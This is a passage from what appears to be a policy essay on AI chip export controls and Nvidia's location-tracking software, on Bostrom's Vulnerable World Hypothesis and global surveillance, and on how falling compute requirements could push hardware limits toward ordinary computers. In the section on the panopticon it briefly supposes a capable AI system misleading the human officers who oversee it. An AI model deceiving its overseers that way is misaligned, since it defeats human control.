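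Huizenga's amendment drops those three provisions. Commerce would still have to study protection against tampering and "any other method" the Secretary thinks suitable for preventing unauthorised use, access or exploitation of chips. That wording is broad enough to bring workload checks back into the study. If Congress passed the June text in December 2026, the first study could take until December 2028, and Commerce would then have two more years to introduce any stronger requirements. It would also have to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

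The register is a larger intrusion than the location checks, though it gets much less attention. Both versions would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Cotton's version would have required only exporters with a licence or other authorisation to supply the information. Huizenga's extends the duty to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing exported chips. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm says that location data would stay with companies unless they found a problem. The system might well run that way, but the text would allow the government to ask for the whole list. The list would mostly name businesses, since few individuals own data-centre chips, and it would not describe their work. American officials could still use it to see who had large amounts of computing power abroad, including in friendly countries.

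Chipmakers have mainly objected to the cost and to the effect on foreign buyers. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and the trade group TechNet asked Congress for a full feasibility review before any mandate. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that foreign customers would see compulsory tracking as a sign of American government control, whatever the technology revealed, and might buy elsewhere. Supporters reply that tracking would allow more exports, because officials who could check where chips went would have less reason to refuse whole countries. Allowing more exports was one of the original bill's stated aims. The argument seems plausible for countries such as Malaysia, but it depends on Washington loosening its other rules, and the June text only asks Commerce to recommend possible changes.

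### From a committee vote to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the bill had gained urgency from the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder the week before. The committee's version required chip checks "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment required them only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own recommendations, which gave the department more room to choose a mild system.

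Supporters then tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy and has passed every year for half a century. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House passed a defence bill without chip restrictions comparable to the Senate's. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, as well as the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times reported that Donald Trump had not publicly supported any of the three, although his officials had worked with Congress on parts of the last two.

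On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package. Eastland reported that this was the last approval they needed from congressional leaders, and that negotiators had made few changes to them. As of 4 December, the Act was very likely to become law, but Congress had not released the final text or voted on it. Putting the Act in the defence bill helps it to pass, but it also means that most members of Congress will never vote on chip tracking by itself. A member who supports a pay rise for soldiers but opposes a register of foreign chip users will have to accept both or reject both.

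### Nvidia's change of position

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. A bill meant to keep chips out of China therefore gave the Chinese government a reason, or at least an excuse, to distrust the chips Nvidia could still sell there.

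In early August, Nvidia responded. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that its chips contained any of the three and argued that they never should. Nvidia compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. It warned that hackers could exploit such controls, and cited the Clipper chip, a failed US attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encryption hardware. But Nvidia accepted optional software tools that customers knew about and controlled, and delay-based location checks can meet that condition. Cotton's bill didn't directly require the features Nvidia opposed, although it did instruct Commerce to study ways of altering smuggled chips.

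In December 2025 Nvidia announced software of the kind it had said it could accept. Tom's Hardware describes an optional program that estimated the chips' location from chip data and network delays. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way to manage large data centres. It became Fleet Intelligence, which has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program only reads information from the servers and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. The program's code is public, so customers can check what it sends. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it can also use attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings.

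In 2026, Nvidia first required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the tool if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings better access to scarce chips. On 30 November, it announced that enrolment was compulsory for every foreign "neocloud", a company that specialises in renting out AI chips. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer senators' questions about export controls three days after the announcement, so it had an obvious reason to show that it was taking action.

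Nvidia can fairly say that it has kept the promise in its 2025 statement. Nothing it has announced would let it turn off a customer's chips, and customers know the software is there. But their consent means less when they can refuse only by no longer buying from the dominant supplier. The requirement also weakens the industry's claim that tracking may be technically infeasible, since Nvidia now relies on tracking. Nvidia has left out important details, including a starting date and exactly how auditors would verify a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia announced no penalties for customers who don't comply.

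Fleet Intelligence also collects more than a delay-based check would. Converge Digest reports that it records each chip's workload, memory traffic, power use and temperature, and whether its connections to other chips are working. Data-centre managers need this information to find faults. It doesn't include customers' data or conversations, but power use and network activity might let Nvidia infer that a customer was training a large model. Nvidia says the government audits are about identity and location, and there is no evidence that officials will receive the rest.

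The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm uses this to defend the Act, arguing that companies already gather far more about their customers than a location check would reveal. That is true, and it should reassure people who worry mainly about the check itself, but not those who worry about the tracking system as a whole, because the additional data already exists and a government might ask for it. The Act would be safer than Nvidia's requirement in one respect, since Commerce would have to consult the public and consider confidentiality, while Nvidia can change its conditions of sale without doing either. But a company that breaks the Act would be violating federal export law, whereas a customer who breaks Nvidia's conditions risks losing a supplier.

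### From where a chip is to who uses it

A Chinese company can use a chip without smuggling it by renting time on one in Malaysia over the internet. Location checks will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia. American officials have therefore begun to regulate the customer as well as the chip's location.

Since November 2023, before the Chip Security Act, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, even when the chips go somewhere else. Commerce confirmed in May 2026 that this rule was still in force, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026). The rule also applies when only the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese, so a Chinese firm could not avoid it by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. But the firm could still use chips owned by a Malaysian company by becoming its customer.

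A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals with that arrangement. Kasanmascheff reports that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator may also need one to start supplying such a company from chips it already has, so a new contract can bring a chip under the rule even if the chip never moves. Martin reports that the new rules also require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

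To follow the rule, a data-centre operator has to know who its large customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they use. This know-your-customer duty intrudes on users more than a delay-based check does, but it does not require the operator to read their data or find out what they are training. The word "significant" should exempt a student who rents one chip for an afternoon, although much depends on where officials set the threshold. A rule for selling certain chips to China itself already goes further, requiring licence applicants to list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are (Federal Register, 2026).

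The export rules are therefore moving towards the approach that Hoefer preferred when he criticised location tracking. He argued, probably rightly, that closer vetting of customers and better monitoring of cloud services would catch intermediaries that tracking would miss. But this alternative requires companies to learn more about their users, which should concern people who oppose tracking on privacy grounds.

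Honest firms bear the burden too. Richard Rudometkin, a vice-president of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He supported more safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region".

Nvidia has said it will apply the November rule worldwide and has asked Congress to give it a firmer legal basis. The House has passed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to chips if it judged that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. Under the bill, a Chinese company could need American permission to rent a chip that a Malaysian firm had bought legally and never moved.

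## Does the logic of catastrophic risk justify mass surveillance?

Export rules on chips affect companies that buy or rent data-centre hardware, but some critics think anyone who takes catastrophic technologies seriously must end up wanting to watch everybody. As proof, they most often cite Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. Thierer attacks Bostrom's ideas about preventive policing, and Thiel casts him as a servant of the Antichrist. The article does describe a worldwide surveillance system and gives a reason to want one. But Bostrom claims less for that reason than his critics suggest, and it applies to some technologies much more than to others.

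### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Atomic bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have caused a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because other physicists would have worked it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have closed physics departments,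 confiscated glass and batteries, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot, and many cities would still have burned. In the pessimistic version, factions would have fought nuclear civil wars until nobody could build a bomb.

The vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

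- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't reliably stop a small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

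He then sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | How the danger arises | Bostrom's example | Whose behaviour matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes": anyone can make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Anyone with ordinary materials |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong incentives to cause mass destruction | "Safe first strike": whichever country launches its nuclear weapons first survives mostly unharmed | A few governments |
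| 2b | Many people profit from slightly harmful actions that add up to a disaster | "Worse global warming": temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | A large part of the population |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that its inventors overlook | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the planet into strange matter | The people who develop it |

A weapon that isn't very easy to make can still count as an "easy nukes" danger if it is destructive enough. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that killed billions after a single release. If the same team could make only one small atomic bomb in that time, most cities would probably survive.

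### From the black ball to the panopticon

Bostrom's argument for surveillance and global governance runs roughly as follows:

1. The urn may contain a black ball, and if invention continues, somebody will eventually draw it.
2. Stopping all invention is unrealistic, and would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Slowing down particularly dangerous research is sensible, but may only buy time.
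3. Changing people's motives would not be enough, because a few destructive people would almost certainly remain.
4. Narrower measures each fail against some black balls. Researchers elsewhere can rediscover a secret, governments can't remove materials that are already everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die.
5. A general ability to survive black balls therefore requires both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance, although one of them might be enough against a particular danger.
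6. If individuals can cause mass destruction with ordinary materials, states must be able to notice and stop anyone who starts preparing to do so. That requires close to universal surveillance in real time.
7. If the danger comes from governments, or from a government that refuses to police its own citizens, some global authority must be able to make them comply.
8. Both capacities would take years to build, while the warning might come only days or hours before the disaster. There is therefore a reason to build them before anyone knows that they are necessary.

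Step 5 depends on wanting protection against every kind of black ball. Someone worried about only one technology may be able to stop at step 4, because a narrower measure could work against that technology even if it fails against other dangers.

To show what step 6 might involve, Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag sends out encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take their tags off only in places with enough other sensors. The system blurs intimate parts of the body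 and can hide faces until an investigator needs them, while software and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a footnote, Bostrom says he gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose, as a reminder of how such a system could be used.

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. For 8 billion people, that would be about $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is a hypothetical future price, though people often treat it as a cost estimate. Bostrom also thinks the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

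Relying on these savings would undermine one of Bostrom's own limits. He says the hypothesis supports only the ability to stop acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as destroying a city. But a government that pays for the panopticon by using it against theft and drug dealing would go beyond that purpose from the first year.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

Bostrom calls his conclusion a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether it is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says he leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance because people already know them, and that he has not worked out whether surveillance would be desirable overall.

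People often miss these qualifications. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, quotes Bostrom as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but the same article says he suggested introducing the tags when he spoke with Chris Anderson, the head of TED. The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks some academic critics have also misunderstood Bostrom, including Hobson and Corry in *Existential security* (2023). In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković reads Bostrom as arguing that the measures' potential for totalitarianism grows only in proportion to the threat.

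Bostrom himself lists several dangers. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions, or let an intolerant majority persecute people with unusual lifestyles and unpopular beliefs. People who thought everything they said was on the record might become bland and cautious. A harmful ideology or interest group that captured a world government might block alternatives permanently. Such a government could also seem less legitimate than a national one and drift from the public interest. Even a surveillance system that was usually switched off would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

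As a safeguard, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. He does not claim this would work in practice.

Still, critics who see an authoritarian side to the paper are reading it correctly, although the statements that alarm them are conditional. Bostrom says that if one malicious act could start a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even a single country to lack surveillance or some equally reliable safeguard. A country that refused because of a constitutional right to privacy would, he says, be a "delinquent" member of the international community. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis alone is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else would suffice, and he thinks some increase in the risk of totalitarianism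 might be worth accepting.

Bostrom's practical advice is much milder. He suggests concentrating at first on areas where black balls seem most likely, with background checks in some biology laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, know-your-customer rules for biotechnology suppliers and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA. Bostrom warns that such measures would cover only some dangers and might not last.

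### How many people want mass destruction

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Bostrom's apocalyptic residual groups together very different people. Most terrorists want something other than destruction, so governments can sometimes negotiate with them. Cults that want to end the world for its own sake are much rarer and probably less competent, and they would also need the means to do it. The post also observes that terrible attacks already seem fairly easy but rarely happen. Perhaps they are harder than they look, or existing defences work better than people realise.

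Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion, would use a city-destroying weapon regardless of the punishment. The figure is a guess, but he has some evidence that such people exist, since both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

Cutting the number of would-be attackers may help less than expected. Suppose each of those 8,000 people could kill a million others. Bostrom defines devastation as about 1.2 billion deaths, so 1,200 attackers would be enough, and cutting the total from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent it. He estimates that halving the number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. The objection is therefore a good one for weapons that take rare skill and many separate attacks,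 but weak for a germ that one person could release.

Ćirković adds that surveillance might create more people who want to destroy the world. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If harsh policing makes more people hate humanity, governments might respond with even harsher policing. A novel isn't evidence of how common this would be, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how many people totalitarian governments have radicalised this way.

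Suppose that 8,000 attackers would succeed without surveillance, and that surveillance would stop 99 per cent of attackers but make ten times as many people want to attack. The number who succeeded would then fall to 800. That would be a huge improvement if each attack destroyed one city, but no improvement if a single attack could kill billions, because one success would be enough to cause the catastrophe. Bostrom's argument for the panopticon is strongest for this second kind of weapon, and there the panopticon would have to be almost perfect.

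### Whether surveillance would be a catastrophe itself

A surveillance system that can stop any small group from destroying a city can also be used to prevent people from organising an opposition party. The Forum post argues that the people who ran the system could use it to stay in power, perhaps permanently. Malicious people would try to get jobs in the surveillance service, since working there would be one of the few remaining ways to do great harm. Governments have also committed the worst massacres in history, so giving them more power is a questionable way to prevent mass killing.

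Bostrom could accept nearly all of this, since he lists many of the same dangers. His main reply is that by building a surveillance system with proper safeguards in calm times, a democracy might avoid a much more brutal one built in a panic after terrorists destroy several cities. People tend to give governments more power in emergencies. But building the system early helps only if the safeguards are still working when the emergency comes, and a frightened government might remove them. It could do so quickly, because the cameras would already be in place.

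Bostrom's case also requires worldwide surveillance, and according to the Forum post, everyone is very unlikely to agree to that democratically. If some countries refused, people could prepare attacks there, and people in the other countries would lose their privacy for much less protection. If powerful countries forced the rest to join, the system would start without consent in many of the places it covered.

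Mistakes would be another problem. Suppose 8,000 people are planning attacks, and the system identifies them all but also wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In a world of 8 billion people, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every attacker. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even that ratio would require the system to wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000. Officers could clear many people by watching the recordings, and Bostrom mentions gentler options, such as keeping suspects away from dangerous equipment or making only people on a special list wear tags. But those options require knowing whom to suspect, which is difficult if almost anybody could be an attacker.

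For people who worry about AI, the panopticon has the added disadvantage of giving AI systems a live view of nearly everyone's life and influence over where the police go. Human officers make the final decisions in Bostrom's version, but a much more capable AI system might be able to mislead them easily.

### Open societies and their defences

Defenders of free research argue that a dangerous technology can usually be countered with another technology. Vaccines, air filters and protective clothing could reduce the threat from engineered diseases without cameras in people's homes. The more people who are free to experiment, the sooner somebody may find a defence. A surveillance state might suppress that work by accident, or on purpose if new industries threatened its power. The Forum post, drawing on the privacy scholar Neil Richards, adds that people need some privacy to develop strange ideas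 before defending them in public.

Bostrom agrees that defences matter. He wants governments and scientists to speed up protective technologies, including better air filtration and monitoring for disease outbreaks, and slow down dangerous ones. But he disagrees with the defenders of free research about timing, because a defence that arrives ten years after an easily made weapon may be too late, and faster research could also bring the weapon sooner. Some weapons may never have an adequate defence, and he suspects nuclear bombs are among them.

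Open societies have produced excellent medicines and vaccines, but so far they have only had to deal with technologies whose harms fell short of catastrophe. Their record is good evidence that freedom helps people solve problems, but much weaker evidence that people will find a solution before a problem kills a billion of them.

Ćirković suggests that researchers look inside the urn by mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that they can recognise black balls early and leave them alone. This would intrude much less on ordinary people than the panopticon would. But terrorists could use the same map to find dangerous inventions, and it might be least reliable for surprising discoveries. Even Ćirković accepts that something like the panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

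### Whether small probabilities can justify anything

If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can seem to justify enormous sacrifices. Critics worry that someone could defend any policy this way by imagining a terrible enough disaster. The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears. His *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), which responded to the idea before Bostrom published the final article, warned against relying too much on governance.

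Bostrom's case for surveillance weakens as the hypothesis becomes less probable, so small probabilities justify less than this objection suggests. Suppose surveillance would completely prevent a disaster that killed 1.2 billion people. It would save 12 million lives on average if the chance of that disaster were 1 per cent, but only 1,200 if the chance were one in a million. Hardly anyone would record every conversation on Earth to save 1,200 people. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold for disaster well below human extinction, so his argument does not need infinite or astronomical stakes.

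The objection is stronger against people who also count everyone who might live in the future. For them, extinction would prevent so many lives that even a one-in-a-million chance of it could outweigh almost any present sacrifice. But a permanent world dictatorship would also harm all those future people, and surveillance might make one more likely. Anyone who takes tiny risks of extinction this seriously has to do the same with tiny risks of permanent tyranny. Whether surveillance is justified then depends on which of two very uncertain probabilities is larger, and the number of future people does not help to estimate either.

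### What kind of danger AI would be

Bostrom says fairly little about AI in the paper, and when he treats it as a danger, he mostly has powerful actors in mind. In a footnote on the race to build superintelligence, he describes a leading developer that must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to someone who takes bigger risks. He classes this with the safe-first-strike danger, because strong incentives push a few powerful actors towards disaster. He is unsure whether watching ordinary citizens would help with dangers of this kind, and thinks it could make conflict between countries worse. To address them, he proposes an international authority that can restrain governments and regulate development races.

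AI could also fit his strangelets example. Every developer might think a system was safe, and all of them might be wrong. More caution would help, but only if a less careful developer didn't go ahead with the same system soon afterwards. Here too, the developers would be the ones to supervise.

The number of people who can build a dangerous system makes an enormous difference. If *n* groups can each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent probability *p* of doing so, the chance that at least one of them will is:

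1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one group in a million would deliberately cause a catastrophe, the chance of one is about 0.002 per cent with 20 capable groups, 1 per cent with 10,000 and 63 per cent with a million. Accidents and races between developers don't require anyone to want a disaster. If each of 20 developers had a 5 per cent chance of releasing an uncontrollable system, the total risk would be about 64 per cent. Twenty careless companies could therefore be as dangerous as a million groups in which malice is very rare, but a government could supervise those companies without watching the public.

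If a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, the number of people able to misuse it could grow very quickly, even if only a handful of companies were able to make it. Governments would then have to watch different things depending on the harm. People using the model to make a pathogen would still need materials and equipment, so controls on laboratories and DNA suppliers might stop most of them. Those controls would not stop someone using a model that could do catastrophic damage from an ordinary computer.

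Bostrom expects some black balls to be hard to use at first and to become easier to use over several years. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty are meant to prevent that change in AI. People who oppose the restrictions on grounds of academic freedom may be right, but without them, controls on a few large sites might work only for a while.

If building and using a dangerous system both take thousands of chips, Bostrom's argument supports watching only the few places that have them. But if anyone can build or run one at home, the argument extends to every home. Neck cameras would not be enough in that case, because a program can keep running after its owner leaves the room, so governments would have to monitor the computers too.

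## Would limits on large data centres spread to ordinary computers?

Like Howard, many critics of a halt predict that it would start with data centres and spread to everybody's laptop. Haldar's video script *AI doomers will doom us* presents an extreme version of this prediction. He argues that because people can also train AI on the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, officials would have to police all computation and get rid of encryption. They would then, he says, need to put watchdogs in every chip factory and monitor electricity use for signs of secret training.

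MIRI's draft treaty covers chip factories and electricity use, so Haldar is right about those. His argument that limits would spread from graphics processors to all computers is weaker. An ordinary processor can train a model in principle, but it is far too slow to build a frontier model. A law can therefore cover sixteen H100s and exempt a laptop. This difference in speed matters less every year, though, because better algorithms and data let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

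### How a fixed limit weakens

Suppose the computing power needed for some ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. If it starts at *C*, then after *t* years it will be:

*C* ÷ *r*ᵗ

A limit on the number of chips has to fall in the same proportion to give the same protection. If it falls threefold each year, a limit of sixteen chips would reach one chip after log 16 ÷ log 3, or about two and a half years. The table gives the result for other rates. The last column uses MIRI's estimate that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers.

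| Yearly fall in requirements | From 16 H100s to one H100 | From 16 H100s to one home computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 20-fold | 11 months | 1.3 to 1.7 years |

Home computers also get faster, which would shorten the times in the last column.

The treaty's limits on training would weaken in the same way. The ban begins at 10²⁴ operations. At the threefold rate, a model that takes that many operations now would take only 10²² after about four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the authorities.

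These figures show when a limit would stop giving today's protection, but nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous system needs, so we can't use them to predict when a home computer would become dangerous. If such a system needed 10²⁷ operations with present methods, a limit of 10²⁴ would have a thousandfold margin, which would last about six years at the threefold rate and four at the sixfold rate. A stricter limit at the start therefore postpones the need to tighten it. MIRI's low thresholds would burden universities and small companies, but they would give governments longer before they had any reason to look at private homes.

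### How fast requirements are falling

MIRI's treaty team uses the threefold figure, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That study covers the years 2012 to 2023 and looks only at the first, most compute-intensive phase of training. More recent estimates are mostly higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To estimate how much ability rises with computing power, the team compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same methods throughout each family. They attributed the improvement in leading models that extra computing power didn't explain to better methods and data. Their central estimate is that the computing power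 needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, but the range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of family, since the estimate is fourfold using Llama 2 and twentyfold using Llama 3.1.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, takes a simpler approach. For each of several levels of ability, he measured how quickly the least computing power used to train a model to that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was sixteenfold a year, and an average giving more weight to the better-documented levels was nearly sixtyfold. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models outperformed another that was seven and a half months older, despite being trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

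Scher's best guess is twentyfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. One commenter called the method unreliable because its results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. He still predicted a thirteenfold fall over the following year on Scher's measure, but thought the measure would exaggerate real progress because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests.

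Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and settles on a roughly tenfold fall in requirements each year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Its author, who worked on some of the estimates, calls the evidence shoddy. It seems safe to say that requirements fall severalfold each year, but the rate is too uncertain to base a law on any particular number.

Scher's figures are for copying an existing level of ability, which takes much less compute than reaching a new one. A developer who follows another knows that the goal is achievable and can distil the other's model into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability using 3 per cent of its training compute. But someone has to train the large model first, and most estimates of the small model's training compute leave that out.

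The timing of a halt therefore matters a great deal. If governments halted development before anyone had built a dangerous model, a secret project would have nothing dangerous to copy, and Scher's rates would be little help in predicting how soon it could succeed. If they halted it afterwards, the rate of copying would measure how quickly the ability to reproduce the model was spreading, and the chip limit would have to fall much faster.

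### Restricting research to avoid monitoring homes

MIRI's treaty team largely agrees with the critics that a limit on chips alone would have to spread to ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues write that if the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling threefold a year, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and say that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Their main reason for restricting research is to avoid this, since the limit can stay where it is if nobody finds better algorithms.

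The computing power needed for AI could also fall suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut requirements about sevenfold by itself, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A gradual decline would give governments time to respond, but a sudden one might not. Completely different approaches to AI might need very little hardware from the start.

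A limit on hardware would still allow a lot of AI progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute had stayed constant, leading models would still have improved at a little over half their recent pace. To halt progress completely, a government would therefore also need some way to slow research.

MIRI is not planning to search people's laptops, despite some critics' accusations, but other critics are right that its plan replaces one intrusion with another. The exchange is good for the general public, because billions of people use computers while perhaps tens of thousands have the skills that the research rules target. For those researchers, the rules are more intrusive than monitoring built into a graphics card, because they limit what researchers can investigate, teach and publish.

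The research ban would also have to work extremely well. If it only halved the pace of progress, so that requirements fell threefold every two years, the sixteen-chip limit would have to drop to one chip after five years instead of two and a half. MIRI says the halt might need to last for decades. For the limit to take thirty years to reach one chip, requirements could fall by only about 9 per cent a year, compared with 67 per cent when they fall threefold a year. A few talented people working in a country that ignored the treaty could quickly make more progress than that.

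If the ban failed, governments would have to lower the chip limit, find another defence or give up on the halt. The people who proposed the treaty would have moral objections to monitoring home computers, and there is no reason to doubt their sincerity, but governments would make the decision. Officials who believed that the alternative was human extinction might well choose home monitoring as the lesser evil. That possibility is the critics' best reason to distrust a limit that starts at sixteen chips.

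### Whether a cap would slow progress by itself

A limit on chips might slow research even without a ban on it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced improvements in a small modern language model to see how much each had contributed. Together, the improvements they tested had reduced the computing needed for training by a factor of less than 10. Including other improvements from the research literature brought the factor to less than 100, compared with the standard estimate of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023.

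Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing progress came from changes that help more as models get bigger. A transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the older design it replaced to reach one level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending these trends to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives a total saving of about 3,400-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. On this account, much of the apparently steady progress came from computing budgets growing about fourfold a year rather than from new discoveries. They conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, might substantially slow algorithmic progress.

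Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test. Researchers with only sixteen chips might have a brilliant idea but lack the computing power to discover its value.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. Epoch AI points out that Gundlach's team extended its results across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect of scale in its own data and judged it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the effect but suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to huge models because budgets were growing. If governments capped computing power, researchers would have good reason to look for methods that work on small machines.

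The slower progress that Gundlach's team found at small scales also gives little reassurance about home computers. Their largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, which a home computer could perform in an afternoon. In a year, the same computer could come within a factor of ten of the 2023 scale, where the team estimated that the savings were already enormous. Their finding is more useful as evidence about future discoveries, since a cap would stop the growth in computing power that made earlier ideas so valuable. If that is right, governments could manage with narrower research restrictions than MIRI's, because the cap itself would make new discoveries less valuable.

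Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that limits on hardware would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly if AI systems can do research themselves and keep improving their own software on existing hardware. An Epoch AI analysis expects a shortage of computing power to slow this process, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a single year at around 15 per cent. At that speed, within six months even a home computer would be able to do more than sixteen specialised chips, the most the limit allows, can do today.

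### Thresholds that can rise

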